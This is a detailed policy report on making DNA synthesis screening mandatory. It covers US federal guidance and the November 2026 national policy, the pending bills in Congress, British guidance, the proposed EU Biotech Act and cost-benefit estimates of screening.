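# Making DNA Synthesis Screening Mandatory: Bills, National Guidance and Their Use in AI Regulation Debates

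## What is DNA synthesis screening, and why was voluntary screening thought insufficient?

DNA synthesis screening is the practice of checking an order for synthetic DNA before filling it. The provider checks whether the sequence could help someone build a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and who is ordering it. Synthetic nucleic acids are DNA or RNA that a company or a machine makes to a specified sequence, by chemical or enzymatic means, instead of copying it from an organism. Biologists routinely buy them for vaccine research, diagnostic tests and the engineering of yeast and bacteria. American companies began screening voluntarily in the mid-2000s. In 2024 the federal government made screening a condition of research grants, and in November 2026 it added outside verification and penalties. Buyers who take no federal money can still order from any provider, so several bills in Congress would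 place the requirement on sellers instead.

The concern goes back to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesized poliovirus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) treats this as the moment when it became clear that the technology was dual-use, meaning useful to both honest researchers and attackers. Until then, keeping dangerous viruses from attackers had mostly meant guarding physical samples. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Federal Register, 2023) that someone who wants to do harm with an agent no longer needs direct access to it or to its natural genetic material.

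### What happens to an order

Companies that make and sell synthetic nucleic acids to order are called providers. A customer usually orders through a provider's website by pasting in a string of the letters A, C, G and T, each standing for one nucleotide. The customer pays and receives a tube of the DNA some days or weeks later. For example, a university virologist working on a vaccine might order a 1,500-nucleotide gene that codes for a surface protein of a tightly regulated virus.

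The first step is sequence screening, in which software compares the order with a database of known sequences and looks for matches to dangerous pathogens and toxins. Under the 2024 federal framework, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, providers were to check every 200-nucleotide window of an order. The virologist's gene contains about 1,300 such windows, if each starts one nucleotide after the last. Checking in windows keeps a long harmless stretch from hiding a short worrying one. The software also checks the protein that the DNA codes for, since many different DNA sequences can code for the same protein.

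A window counted as a "sequence of concern", meaning one that needed follow-up, if its best match in the database belonged to an agent on a federal control list. The list of Biological Select Agents and Toxins applied to all orders, and the Commerce Control List also applied to international ones. Sequences identical to one in an unregulated organism were exempt, because dangerous microbes share many genes for basic cell functions with their harmless relatives and providers would otherwise have to investigate many meaningless matches. Providers could also set aside sequences that met the definition but posed no known risk.

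This method is easy to apply, but a provider that matches a sequence to a list learns where the sequence comes from and rather little about what it does. HHS recognized this weakness in 2023, when it recommended expanding screening to all sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, as knowledge of their functions and better screening methods became available. The 2024 framework also let each provider choose its screening software, which could be a purchased service, an open-source tool or one written in-house. Two providers could therefore presumably reach different answers about the same order.

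Customer screening means checking whether the buyer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the order. The virologist is easy to check because the university exists, the virologist works there, and the delivery address is a laboratory. A new company with no website and a residential address would take longer to check.

The software will flag the virologist's order, and a staff member with some training in biology then has to review it. The reviewer examines the match, asks the customer what the gene is for, and may ask for evidence that the university's biosafety committee has approved the work. If the answers are satisfactory, the provider makes the gene and ships it. If they aren't, the provider refuses the order, and reports it to the FBI if it looks suspicious. The provider keeps a record in either case. Much of the expense of screening probably comes from this step, through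 staff hours and delayed orders.

Benchtop synthesizers complicate screening because they make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, where no outside company sees each sequence. A rule covering them has to either apply when the manufacturer sells the machine or require the machine itself to screen sequences.

### Screening by choice

Private firms built the first version of this system. According to Epstein and colleagues, these firms developed screening software in the mid-2000s that gene synthesis companies could choose to use. They report that policy analysts then recommended uniform guidelines, and the companies formed consortia that bought software or wrote their own. The most important consortium here is the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, a member, describes it in *Sequence Screening* as an independent, industry-led group that develops a standard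 protocol and applies it to DNA orders. The protocol covers customers as well as sequences.

The government followed in 2010, when HHS issued guidance as voluntary best practice. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls it the first comprehensive federal guidance on the subject. The industry turned the guidance into standards, which it updated in 2017, and HHS finished its own revision in 2023. The revision was for users of synthetic DNA as well as sellers, and *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, points them to a companion guide that works through possible scenarios. Epstein and colleagues call the whole history a progression of reactive steps by government and private entities, which seems fair.

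A company that ignored the voluntary screening guidance faced no federal penalty, and HHS had no routine way of finding out which companies ignored it.

### Where voluntary screening fell short

One argument against voluntary screening is that it puts careful companies at a competitive disadvantage. A careful provider pays for software and for staff to follow up on flagged orders, and the delays annoy customers. A careless rival avoids all of this and can charge less or deliver sooner. The careful firm gains little in return, since the benefit of a prevented attack goes to everyone. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published in November 2026 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, reports that the White House now accepts this reasoning: the preamble to its latest policy notes that responsible firms have had to compete against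 firms that skip safeguards.

Companies seldom ask for regulation, but NTI points out that major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the entire American market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts industry support for codified rules among the sources of the policy's political momentum, along with bipartisan interest in national security, but also lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own ends, as a risk to manage. A firm that already screens loses little when the law makes its rivals screen too, and it may gain a good deal if the law matches its existing system. The endorsements are therefore decent evidence that careful firms feel undercut by rivals that don't screen, but weaker evidence that any particular rule is a good one.

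The other argument comes from testing. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 providers shipped material they should have questioned. Esvelt helped found a nonprofit that offers screening software, so he has a stake in the subject, and this was one test at one time. It measured whether providers ask questions, not whether an attacker could have used what arrived. Even so, a failure rate that high is hard to attribute to a few bad firms, and under voluntary guidance nobody had a duty to run such a test or act on the result.

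### Tying screening to research grants

The White House first responded through federal funding. On 29 April 2024, its science policy office, known as OSTP, issued the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which President Biden's executive order on artificial intelligence had required. The framework's stated purpose was to manage the risks of AI in synthetic biology, but its mechanism did not involve AI. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, researchers could, as a condition of federal life sciences funding, buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop machines only from providers and manufacturers that followed the framework.

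Providers attested to their own compliance with the framework. According to a forum summary, *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, they had to attest to screening customers and sequences, reporting suspicious orders to the FBI, retaining records and meeting some basic information security requirements. Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, for example, promises on its website to update its attestation as soon as possible if it falls out of compliance. The promise is sensible, but it relies on the company to report on itself, and the test purchases had given reason to doubt that a company's own account was enough.

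On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research, which directed federal agencies to revise or replace the framework. The order kept the framework's aim and called for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, the same three adjectives the Biden White House had used a year earlier. EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biology researchers, quoted this wording with approval. AEI notes that the order added an instruction to build in enforcement. Members of Congress also asked the White House for mandatory standards, in a letter cited by ARI (2026), an advocacy group. Representative Julia Brownley led the letter, and five members of each party signed it.

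The replacement arrived 15 months late. In the meantime, nobody could be sure what the rule would be, and as recently as June 2026 Epstein and colleagues described the path forward as uncertain.

### The November 2026 policy

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, also known as NSTM-6. Like the 2024 framework, it limits whom recipients of federal money may buy from. Recipients and subrecipients of federal life sciences funding will have to get their synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from "Adherent Suppliers". HHS, working with the Department of Agriculture, will keep a public list of these suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a company that trains research staff.

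To get on the list, a supplier has to do the following:

- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener, meaning a screening service, that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify the identity of its customers;
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities;
- keep its screening records, including its dealings with customers, for at least eight years.

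The largest change from 2024 is who does the checking. NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, will write the screening standards and maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. NTI adds that NIST will also "red-team" screeners and suppliers, probing them for failures as an adversary might. Esvelt's group ran such a test once, and NIST will do so officially and repeatedly. Verified screeners will report flagged orders straight to authorities such as the FBI, so reporting will no longer depend on the company that could lose the sale. Benchtop machines will have to refuse any job a verified screener has not authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked.

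The penalties fall on the buyer. Compliance will be relevant to federal payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, so a university that receives grant money while buying from an unlisted supplier could face a fraud case. A violator can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so purchasing departments are likely to pay attention.

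The government will phase in the policy over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting in the journal *Science*. That means it will take full effect in October 2027. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but noted that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding. If NIST is late, the rest will probably be late too, since suppliers can't use verified screeners until NIST has verified some.

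Other biologists had different complaints. Esvelt welcomed the policy, but thinks the 50-nucleotide threshold still allows split orders, in which a buyer divides a sequence among several providers so that none of them sees the whole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies to new benchtop machines, but only encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs for those already in laboratories. She also noted that there are many ways to alter DNA without ordering it, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

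For the bills in Congress, the policy's most important limit is whom it covers. Venture-funded start-ups, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from any supplier willing to sell. According to NTI, the policy's text expresses a hope that agencies will implement it in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but it provides no mechanism to bring that about. Suppliers with both covered and private customers may well screen everyone to avoid running two systems, and Esvelt hopes they will. A supplier that sells only to private buyers has no such reason. It can save the cost of screening and undercut the firms on the government's list, and anyone those firms turn away can try it next. A future president could also revise the policy, much as Trump did with Biden's.

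## What would the bills in the US Congress require, and how far have they got?

A statute could cover the private buyers that NSTM-6 leaves out, and a later president couldn't revoke it without Congress. Members of Congress have introduced several bills on synthesis screening since July 2023, but none has become law. Three of them would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to American buyers to screen their orders, and none of the three has left committee. The only bill to pass either chamber supports technical standards and leaves screening voluntary.

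| Bill | Introduced | Effect on sellers | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing Gene Synthesis Act (S. 2400, H.R. 4702) | July 2023 | Must screen, under health department rules | Lapsed January 2025 |
| Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act (S. 2356) | July 2023 | Updated voluntary guidance | Lapsed January 2025 |
| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029) | April 2025 | Voluntary technical standards | Passed the House, in Senate committee |
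| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) | January 2026 | Must screen, under Commerce Department rules | In Senate committee |
| House bill of the same name (H.R. 10197) | August 2026 | Must screen | In House committee |

### The law that already exists

The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, finds no single federal biosecurity law with enforceable penalties outside the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may hold listed pathogens and toxins. Epstein and colleagues explain that the program also covers the genomes of some listed viruses, so a provider needs government authorization to make these genomes. The program generally does not cover shorter fragments.

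Congress went further once, in a 2004 law that made unauthorized synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime punishable by 25 years to life in prison. The ban also covered viruses with at least 85% of the smallpox virus's gene sequence. That arguably includes vaccinia, the virus used in smallpox vaccine, and DNA companies worried that filling an ordinary order could implicate them in a serious felony. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended repealing the law for this reason.

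The same board recommended mandatory common standards for screening. According to Epstein and colleagues, the government working group that followed chose voluntary guidance instead, because officials could update it more easily and it needed no regulator. The mandatory bills since 2023 have left agencies to decide which sequences are dangerous. This avoids the smallpox mistake, but it means nobody can tell from a bill's text alone how much it would catch.

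### The Securing Gene Synthesis Act

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo, both Democrats, introduced the first bill to make screening mandatory. The *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* (U.S. Congress, 2023) would have amended section 351A of the Public Health Service Act, which authorizes HHS to run its part of the Select Agent Program. HHS already has to write rules that keep listed agents away from terrorists and other criminals. Under the bill, HHS would also have had to:

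- weigh the risks, costs and benefits of different screening rules, and identify ones that could detect misuse with benefits larger than their costs;
- require providers and equipment makers to screen;
- verify that they do so, at least provisionally, and set fees for enforcement;
- limit federal agencies, and any entity receiving federal funds, to buying from verified sellers.

The cost-benefit clause might have caused trouble, because nobody has a good estimate of how likely an attack with mail-order DNA is. HHS would have had to put a value on preventing such an attack, which has no known precedent, and a provider that disliked the resulting rule could have challenged the estimate in court. The bill also set no deadline for the rule and didn't mention customer screening, though HHS could presumably have counted that among the required "screening protocols to detect misuse".

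The duty applied only to DNA and RNA above a "screening threshold". The bill gave no number, but defined the threshold as the shortest length at which screening yields enough information for "an unambiguous analysis" of possible misuse. HHS could have lowered the threshold as software improved. But "unambiguous" is a demanding standard, since a very short sequence can match several organisms, some of them harmless, and providers could have argued for a threshold well above the 50 nucleotides in NSTM-6. The law would not have covered sequences below the threshold, which would have helped a buyer who wanted to avoid screening by splitting an order into short pieces.

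The bill exempted three kinds of product:

- individual nucleotides, and strands below the threshold of the kind laboratories use as primers to start a DNA-copying reaction;
- leftovers from sequencing that are no use for assembling or cloning DNA;
- DNA copied or assembled from existing material, if the provider can't see the sequence design.

It also exempted companies making DNA for their own use, if the sequence had already been screened, and companies using DNA to make another product, unless the customer received the DNA itself. These exemptions are reasonable, but HHS could also have exempted any other class of provider after considering the costs and benefits. A department hostile to the rule could have used that power to remove much of it.

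The bill listed no fines, but a provider that ignored a screening rule could still have been fined under Section 351A. Anyone who breaks rules made under the subsection that the bill would have expanded already faces civil penalties of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for anyone else, before adjustment for inflation.

The penalty for buyers contains a drafting error. The bill would have let the government revoke or withhold research funding from any entity that violated paragraph (E), which deals with fees, but the duty to buy from verified sellers is in paragraph (F). Under this wording, a university could have lost its grants over fees but not for buying from an unverified company. A committee would probably have corrected this, but neither the Senate nor the House version left committee, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

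### Two bills that would keep screening voluntary

A day before Markey's bill, Senators John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced a milder one. The *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2023) would have given HHS a year to update its 2010 screening guidance, with recommendations on sequences, customers, records and safeguards inside synthesis machines. Companies would not have had to follow the guidance. HHS would also have had to keep a list of sequences of concern, take public suggestions for it and give technical assistance to companies that asked. HHS finished its own revision of the guidance later in 2023, which removed much of the reason for the bill, and the bill lapsed too. The 2026 Senate bill also includes provisions for public suggestions and technical assistance.

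The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act has got furthest. Hopkins traces it to a bill that Representatives Yadira Caraveo and Rich McCormick introduced in August 2024. Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, reintroduced it with McCormick, a Georgia Republican, in April 2025. The *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), as amended for the House floor, would direct NIST to research how well screening works, how to secure databases of dangerous sequences and how to check that a provider's system works as intended. NIST would also convene a consortium of companies, universities, nonprofits and customers, and report its findings within 18 months of the consortium's first meeting.

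The bill authorizes $5 million a year from 2027 to 2031. The money would come from funds already authorized for NIST's laboratories, and Congress would still have to appropriate it. The sum is modest, but NSTM-6 gives NIST a lot of related work with no guaranteed budget.

The House passed the bill by voice vote on 20 July 2026, under a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. According to the *Congressional Record* entry *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), Representative Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, assured members that the bill "does not create a new regulatory regime". The committee's summary, *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, promotes it as biosecurity "without regulation". Nobody spoke against it. The vote is therefore good evidence that the House supports better screening, but almost no evidence that it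 would vote to make screening mandatory. The bill went to the Senate the next day, and BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, does not list it as having passed there.

### The 2026 mandate

On 29 January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced what Hopkins calls the first bipartisan bill to require screening by the private sector. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would move responsibility for screening from HHS to the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, and give the department one year to write the rules. It would cover anyone who synthesizes and sells nucleic acids, or makes and sells synthesis equipment, to people in the United States.

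The rules would require providers to screen orders for every sequence on a federal list, and to verify each customer's identity and legitimacy. Commerce would draw up the list with advice from other agencies, industry and academics. The public could suggest additions, and Commerce could provisionally add new threats through an expedited procedure. Commerce would have to review the rules at least every two years, which partly addresses the objection that binding rules go out of date.

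Auditors would check that providers had properly examined orders and customers, and would place test orders at random intervals, much as Esvelt's group did. A provider that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before it could lose its certified status. The Attorney General could sue a provider that broke the screening rules for up to $500,000 if it was an individual, or $750,000 if it was a company. The bill doesn't specify whether that ceiling applies to each violation or to the whole case. A court could also order the provider to stop the violation.

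Some provisions would reduce the burden on honest buyers. Universities and other institutions with a good record could get an expedited review, which could help the virologist from the earlier example. A start-up with no record would go through the ordinary process. Commerce could also exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks.

ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a supporters' summary, describes a federal funding "hook" as one of the bill's enforcement mechanisms. The bill prohibits recipients of federal funds, not just life sciences grantees, from buying from non-compliant providers. But its damages apply only to the duties to screen sequences and customers, so it sets no penalty for a buyer who ignores the prohibition. NSTM-6 fills this gap for life sciences grantees. The bill also refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that doesn't exist.

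The bill also does not require providers to report suspicious orders or keep records. These omissions are odd because the 2024 framework already asked for both, and auditors will find it hard to check unrecorded orders. Commerce might be able to add record-keeping through the audit rules, but a requirement to report to the FBI is harder to derive from the text.

The remaining sections cover biosecurity more broadly. The White House science office would have 90 days to review federal oversight of biological risks and plan how to improve it, and NIST would set up a "sandbox" for testing new safeguards and forms of governance. In *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) welcome the bill largely for the 90-day review. They see the basic problem as a lack of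 clear and accountable oversight.

The Office of Senator Tom Cotton lists endorsements of the bill from a congressional commission on biotechnology and from the synthesis companies Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. In April, the American Institute of Physics' tracker page, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, showed no further action and one cosponsor.

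### The House version

Representatives August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced a House bill with the same name on 31 August 2026. *CEO Innovation Policy Update 09.04.26* (2026), from the Massachusetts biotechnology trade association MassBio, describes similar main requirements, namely customer verification and screening against a federal list. It also lists independent compliance reviews, requirements for benchtop machines, and duties to report suspected misuse and keep records. The Senate text lacks the reporting and record-keeping duties. *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, from the bill tracker PolicySoup, shows the bill in the House Energy and Commerce Committee with no recorded activity since.

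NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills. Its preferred version would cover every provider, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, including their sales to foreign customers. The Senate bill, by contrast, covers only sales to people in the United States, and it mentions resellers of equipment but not companies that resell DNA made by someone else.

### Do the criticisms of the Senate bill hold up?

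A common complaint is that checking orders against a list of known dangers will miss sequences redesigned by AI. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argues that such checks become less reliable when AI can change a sequence while preserving its dangerous function. Hopkins warns that policies focused on lists may quickly become obsolete.

A team led by Microsoft researchers tested four screening tools and reported in *Science* in October 2025 that they missed many AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. After the developers updated the software, the tools caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to still work. The test revealed a serious gap in the tools, but it can't show how many of the proteins would have been dangerous, because the team didn't make them. The Congressional Research Service likewise notes that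 AI-generated designs may not be viable.

The Senate bill is weak on redesigned sequences. It requires providers to screen only for sequences "included in the list", so a provider could arguably comply with software that misses every redesigned version. The bill also directs NIST to develop guidelines for judging new sequences and to research models that predict what a sequence does. Commerce could use this work to write a rule based on function, but the bill doesn't require it to. NTI proposes that Congress authorize NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences, which would help. The criticism justifies amending the bill but not keeping screening voluntary, since companies that screen voluntarily also struggle to detect redesigned sequences. The article in The Scientist supports the bill on similar grounds, arguing that participation has to become mandatory and that the technology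 has to improve.

The provision on split orders has a bigger problem, because the bill says only that Commerce "may" maintain a central system for comparing orders across providers. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*, a forum post, objects to this wording and proposes "shall", with a duty on every provider to submit its orders. The text supports the objection. Providers must have "the ability" to submit information, but the bill doesn't clearly require anyone to build the system or any provider to use it. Even a working system would receive only orders for "potential sequences of concern". Providers would have no obvious reason to submit orders for fragments that each look harmless alone, though these are the most important ones to compare.

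The bill also has few details on benchtop machines. Their makers must implement screening protocols as covered providers, but the bill doesn't specify whether the machines must check each job, stop working when disconnected, or receive updates for as long as they are in use. The forum post recommends all three, with a cutoff of perhaps 50 nucleotides for a disconnected machine. Commerce could probably write such rules under the bill as it stands. Oddly, Hickenlooper and Budd's voluntary bill was more explicit about safeguards inside the machine than this one, which is meant to be binding.

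The Senate bill covers foreign sellers, such as a company in Shenzhen that ships to Boston, but the Attorney General may struggle to collect damages from a firm with no American assets. The forum post suggests putting such firms on the Entity List, a Commerce Department trade blacklist. But that list mainly restricts exports to the firms on it, so it wouldn't by itself stop Americans from buying their DNA.

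AEI is more optimistic about foreign firms, because the United States is the largest market and companies that want access to it will have to comply. Hopkins estimates the US share of synthetic DNA purchases at 30% to 40%, and thinks American rules could plausibly reduce risk from about half of global orders. AEI's argument seems right for large exporters that could lose American customers, but less convincing for small firms that sell little in the United States.

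The other long-standing concern is cost. Epstein and colleagues recount that in 2009, as DNA prices fell, two large manufacturers proposed replacing human review with a fully automated check that was faster and cheaper but less thorough. The manufacturers withdrew the proposal within months, after critics called it less effective than the screening many firms already did. AEI responds to the cost objection by arguing that a mandate protects American companies that already screen, because it shuts out competitors that refuse to.

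That reply works better for established firms than for new ones. Hopkins points out that large companies can more easily afford compliance, so a mandate could entrench them. The bill offers technical assistance to any provider that asks, but has no provision specifically for small ones. Hopkins proposes a competitive market in outside screening services, so that small providers could buy screening instead of building it.

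Hopkins also warns that without validated ways to measure what screening tools catch, mandates could become compliance exercises with little security value. This makes the one-year deadline look tight. The Senate bill directs NIST to develop tests but authorizes no money for the work. Some money for similar research is authorized in the House-passed standards bill, which doesn't require screening. The two bills would work better together than either would alone, so senators who like the standards bill don't need to treat it as a substitute for the mandate.

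### What happens in January

Bills that haven't passed both chambers lapse when a Congress ends, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The standards bill could still become law if the Senate passes the House text before then. But time is short, and Congress also has to deal with government funding, which MassBio says runs only through 11 December. The two mandate bills are very unlikely to pass, because they would have to clear a committee and both chambers in the same few weeks.

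NTI has already turned to the next Congress and is aiming for a combined bill early in the term. Sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill under a new number and start again in committee, though already having a text and industry support will save them some time. Hopkins nonetheless expects gridlock and disputes between committees to threaten even bipartisan bills, and each of the three mandates so far has gone to a different committee. The Congressional Research Service's options for Congress also include writing NSTM-6 into law and leaving the matter to the executive branch.

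## How far have Britain, the European Union and US states moved from guidance to law?

California's governor signed a law on 30 September 2026 that makes screening mandatory for companies that make synthetic DNA in the state or sell it to customers there. Congress hasn't made screening mandatory nationally. Britain still relies on voluntary guidance, and its government said in July 2026 that it aimed to decide within a year whether to make the guidance binding. The European Commission proposed an EU-wide mandate in December 2025, which needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments. New York and New Zealand each have a bill partway through the legislature.

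### What the British guidance recommends

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology issued its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* on 8 October 2024. It is for providers, resellers, makers of benchtop synthesizers and the scientists who use the DNA. Under the guidance, scientists should be open about who they are and what they want the DNA for, and should keep records of any sequences of concern they order.

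Providers should check every customer, including those who order harmless sequences. They should collect the customer's name, address and purpose, plus at least one further item, such as a publication history, the name of a biosafety officer or a VAT number. They should ask customers to update this information at least every 18 months. These checks aren't very demanding, since a new company could give its VAT number as the further item, which shows that it is registered for tax but not that it has a laboratory.

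Screening applies to sequences of 50 nucleotides or more. The software looks for best matches, as under the 2024 American framework, in windows of 50 nucleotides or of the 16 amino acids they code for. The lists of regulated pathogens and toxins come from British laws on terrorism, animal disease, workplace safety and exports. Providers may use a different method if they think it works better.

DSIT also encourages providers to check all of a customer's orders together, including pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides, in case they could be assembled into something dangerous. This would help against a buyer who splits an order into several smaller ones from the same company. For orders split among several companies, DSIT only invites researchers and industry to develop a method for detecting them.

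If an order contains a sequence of concern, the provider should tell the customer and ask what the sequence is for. Warning signs include a customer who can't explain the intended use, insists on an unusual form of payment or wants delivery to an address with no research purpose. If the answers don't resolve the concern, the provider should refuse the order and email the Metropolitan Police. It should keep records for three years, compared with eight under NSTM-6.

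Under the guidance, makers of benchtop machines should sell them only to verified users and build in sequence screening and user authentication. They should also vet customers who buy reagents that only the manufacturer supplies, even if those customers bought their machines before the guidance came out. This would cover some of the older machines that Gronvall worried about in the American policy, but not those that run on ordinary reagents.

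### What British law already requires

Existing law regulates possession of dangerous DNA more strictly than its sale. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, anyone who wants to keep or use a pathogen or toxin listed in Schedule 5 must first notify the Home Office. The schedule covers some DNA too:

- sequences that code for a listed toxin, except for its non-toxic parts;
- sequences from a listed microbe that can encode an infectious form of it;
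- sequences from a listed microbe that make another organism more harmful to people.

An offender can go to prison for up to five years. Users also need a license from the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, to possess certain animal pathogens or DNA that could produce them. Exporters need a license for controlled sequences.

DSIT lists these laws alongside its recommendations. As described there, none of the laws requires a provider to screen an order before making it. A provider that makes Schedule 5 DNA presumably keeps it until shipment, so the provider itself may have to notify the Home Office. That gives it a reason to find out what it is making, but these laws do not require any particular method.

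The guidance can be confusing on this point because it sometimes uses "must" for providers, for example when it states that they "must" ask a customer ordering Schedule 5 DNA for proof of notification. The 2001 Act requires the customer to notify, but only the guidance requires the provider to ask for proof, and it sets no penalty for failing to do so.

### What Britain has done since

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, had already suggested a route to legislation after running a workshop for DSIT in October 2023. Nelson and Rose describe its four stages in *Report launch*. The government would first issue guidance, then provide databases and other support, then help develop performance standards and adversarial tests, and finally require screening by law. Britain has finished the first stage. Its guidance mostly encourages others to do the technical work of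 the second and third, so a law passed soon could require screening before anyone has agreed how to measure whether it works.

DSIT then commissioned RAND Europe, a research institute, to survey providers and users on whether they were following its guidance, with a deadline of 30 January 2026. The survey was voluntary and anonymous, with a promise that firms reporting little or no screening would face no consequences. These terms should have encouraged candor, but companies that screen were probably still more likely to respond. In its July 2026 progress report on the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), the government confirmed that it had surveyed stakeholders but gave no results.

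CLTR published a cost-benefit analysis of screening in December 2025 and presented it to DSIT the following month. In reply to a parliamentary question about the government's view of the analysis, Lord Vallance, a minister, confirmed the presentation and said that DSIT was still monitoring the uptake and effectiveness of its voluntary guidance (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026). He did not comment on the findings.

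The July report went further, with the UK Government aiming to decide within 12 months whether to put the screening guidance on a statutory footing. It also planned to look at options for legislation on biological security "as soon as parliamentary time allows", without committing to a date.

That government left office within weeks. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, a Bloomberg story from August 2026, reported that ministers under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, were considering a law. An unnamed source said one option was to amend existing legislation to make companies verify that their customers were legitimate and report worrying orders. A spokesperson said only that the government was considering what more might be needed. Burnham had also decided to disband the technology department, so the staff who wrote the guidance and commissioned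 the survey may no longer work together. Legislation looks more likely than it did in February, but the government had not publicly committed to it.

### The European proposal

No EU-wide law requires screening, although about 150 companies make custom DNA or RNA in the EU. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) cites a worldwide map of about 1,000 synthesis companies, of which only 69 are known to screen and 16 are known not to. The practices of the rest are largely unknown. Screening covers a larger share of the market by revenue, since five large firms in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium account for almost half of the global gene synthesis market. Providers interviewed for the study had contacts in Britain and the United States for reporting suspicious orders, but didn't know whom to tell in the EU.

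The European Commission has proposed the Biotech Act, a broad measure to support the biotechnology industry that would also make screening mandatory. According to RAND, the mandate would bring synthesis companies and professional users under common rules. Its scope, enforcement and relationship to existing export and biosafety rules were still unsettled in March 2026.

Under RAND's proposal for such a mandate, providers would screen sequences, check customers, keep records and report suspicious activity, and researchers would have to buy from compliant providers. The Commission's research service would maintain the list of sequences, while national agencies would inspect companies, receive reports and impose penalties. This would give providers the European contact they lack, but enforcement could be stricter in some countries than in others. A careless provider would then have a reason to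 set up in a lenient country and sell across the EU.

Cyprus News Agency's *Το Συμβούλιο ΕΕ υιοθέτησε διαπραγματευτική θέση για Οδηγία Ευρωπαϊκής Πράξης για Βιοτεχνολογία* reported on 16 June 2026 that the Council, which represents national governments, had adopted a negotiating position on a companion directive. Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) explains that this directive deals with genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs, so the member states' agreement on it did not settle the screening rules.

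New Zealand has also put a screening mandate into a wider bill, the Gene Technology Bill. When RAND described the bill in March 2026, it was at its second reading, with further parliamentary stages to come. Including screening in a large bill means its supporters do not have to find time for a separate one, but a dispute about something else in the bill, such as modified crops, can delay the mandate.

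### Is a mandate worth the cost?

AEI's *Competitive compliance* cites a British analysis, apparently CLTR's, that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. RAND adapted CLTR's model for its European study, and that version shows roughly how such an estimate works.

The model compares each policy with current practice over ten years. The costs include compliance and the value of research that screening delays, changes, prevents or drives abroad. The benefits are the expected reduction in harm from accidents and attacks involving purchased DNA. RAND estimates average net benefits of €193 million a year from voluntary EU guidance, €1.1 billion from a condition on research funding and €4.6 billion from a mandate. It puts the benefits of the mandate at €6 for every €1 spent.

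The mandate does so much better partly because an attacker can try more than once. If an attacker tries five providers at random, and every provider that screens catches the order, the chance that all five refuse is only 3% when half of all providers screen, but 77% when 95% do. Getting the last few companies to screen therefore matters far more than their market share suggests. This is a good argument against relying on funding conditions, which don't affect companies that have only private customers.

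I'd trust this reasoning more than the totals.

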